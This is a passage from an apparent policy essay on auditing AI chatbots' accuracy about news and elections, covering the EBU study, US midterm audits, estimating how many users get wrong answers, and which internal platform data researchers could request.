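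The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, in 31%, which includes giving no source at all. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three chatbots. The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier, and among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in that study to 37% in this one.

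The 45% figure is weak evidence of how often people get bad answers in ordinary use. The broadcasters began each prompt with a request such as "Use BBC sources where possible", which few people would write, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites removed the blocks for the test. They also chose questions that as many of them as possible had covered. These choices make sense for a study of how assistants treat broadcasters' work.

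The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, since they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one of the four, but they could still have judged all four too harshly. Each broadcaster's project team partly guarded against this by checking every problem that its journalists had called significant.

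Expert grading is also slow. ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected its answers. By the time they published the study in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a newer model.

### Why election audits disagree

Recent American audits have found very different error rates in chatbots' answers about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. A month later, ISD found that 12% of answers were outdated or wrong.

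The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October 2026 for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going to the polls on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

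States United, an American pro-democracy organisation, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026. CyberScoop, apparently describing the same study, reported that both had an error rate of zero in follow-up tests in three states. However, ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primary elections for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

The chatbots may have improved between some of these tests, but the studies' different definitions of an inaccurate answer probably explain much of the spread. An answer that states ten facts is more likely to contain "at least one" error than one that states two. A list that omits a candidate counts as a failure in one study but might pass as accurate in another. These figures are therefore weak evidence that chatbots became three times as accurate between May and June.

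Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, and two of the audits roughly agree. In Dewey Square's test, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with about a tenth of ChatGPT's. ISD also found that Anthropic's model did much worse than OpenAI's.

### From an error rate to a number of people

Suppose the NGO in Berlin sends a chatbot 1,000 scripted prompts about a German election and finds that 100 answers are wrong. The error rate is 10%, give or take about two percentage points for chance, but the NGO still doesn't know how many voters have received a wrong answer.

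An audit might use 900 prompts about common matters, such as when polling stations open, and 100 about unusual situations, such as voting from a hospital abroad. The chatbot might get 18 of the common ones wrong (2%) and 82 of the unusual ones (82%). The number of wrong answers that real users receive depends on how many questions of each kind they ask.

| Real questions about the election | Share about unusual situations | Wrong answers |
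|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 280 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 4,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 420,000 |

The same test result could mean 280 wrong answers or 420,000. Testing ten times as many prompts would make the 10% figure more precise but would not narrow this range. The number of people affected may also differ from the number of wrong answers, because one person may ask several times.

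In the EBU study, journalists found significant problems of any kind, including missing links, in 45% of AI assistants' answers to 30 chosen questions. But Interface's policy brief cites the study as showing that AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45 per cent of the time".

Surveys can give a rough idea of how many people use chatbots for political advice. AlgoSoc reports that 5.9% of Dutch people aged 55 and over said they were likely to ask AI for such advice, and another 9.9% said they might. But people do not always do what they say they will in surveys, and hardly anyone could say afterwards exactly what they had asked.

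### Which internal data would help

| What outside audits cannot show | Internal data that would help | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How often people ask such questions | Weekly totals of messages by topic, country and language | What they asked other services |
| How personal history changes answers | A marker for answers that used memory or earlier messages; existing tests with memory switched off | What the user had read elsewhere |
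| Whether a developer interface matches the app | The instructions and filters used in each, and the dates of changes | Whether the two will still match after the next update |
| How many people received a wrong answer | A random sample of real answers for experts to grade, and the number of users for each topic | How many believed it |

The weekly totals may be the most worthwhile of these to request. They contain no conversations, so they raise fewer privacy concerns than almost anything else a researcher could request. The NGO could also turn its 10% into an estimate of how many wrong answers real users received, by multiplying the number of real questions on each topic by the error rate from its own test.

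The estimate would still be rough, because people word their questions less carefully than researchers do and add details about themselves. Grading a sample of real answers would solve this, but that would require the text of private conversations, which the lab in Leuven left out of its request to OpenAI. The lab's data would therefore show which sources ChatGPT used but not whether the answers were right.

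### What people come to believe

Even complete logs would not show whether a wrong answer misled anyone. If a chatbot gives a voter in Ghent the wrong closing time for her polling station, she may believe it, or she may notice the right time on her polling letter. In Pew's study, people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to other search pages. Some may have found what they needed and others may have given up, but a log would look the same in both cases.

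Experiments and surveys are better for studying beliefs. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI summaries on mock search pages changed people's attitudes and support for policies. A researcher could also ask volunteers what they know about an election before and after they use a chatbot, and compare them with a second group that uses ordinary search. The comparison matters because people also pick up mistakes from websites and friends, so a chatbot with a 10% error rate could still leave some people better informed than they would have been without it.

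### Would better test access be more useful?

Auditors would arguably gain more from better testing tools and donated data than from legal requests. Xu and colleagues needed a lot of engineering to produce one 40-day snapshot of AI Overviews. They want "audit-ready APIs" or data-sharing agreements, which would make such measurements routine.

Speed is the strongest argument for auditing chatbots without internal data. Dewey Square collected answers in October 2026, and NPR reported the results on 2 November, the day before the American midterm elections. Agarwal and Sen finished collecting data in February and had a draft in April. By contrast, the first applicants for non-public data under the DSA waited most of a year without an approval, and a chatbot can change completely in that time. Researchers can also get the text of conversations from volunteers who agree to share it.

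However, the company itself provides test access. An interface for auditors is useful only if it gives the same answers as the app, so researchers would have to keep checking that it does. Like panels, donated data cover rare subjects poorly. A few thousand volunteers might be enough to study clicks, but they would probably ask very few questions about postal voting.

An outside experiment may well be the better way to measure how AI Overviews affect clicks, but only the provider's own counts seem able to show how many people received a wrong answer about an election. Researchers can start testing before they have those counts. The lab could send ChatGPT its own prompts every day before the French election in spring 2027 and publish the error rates immediately. If OpenAI later had to provide totals by topic for the same weeks, the lab could use them to estimate how many wrong answers French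 users had received.
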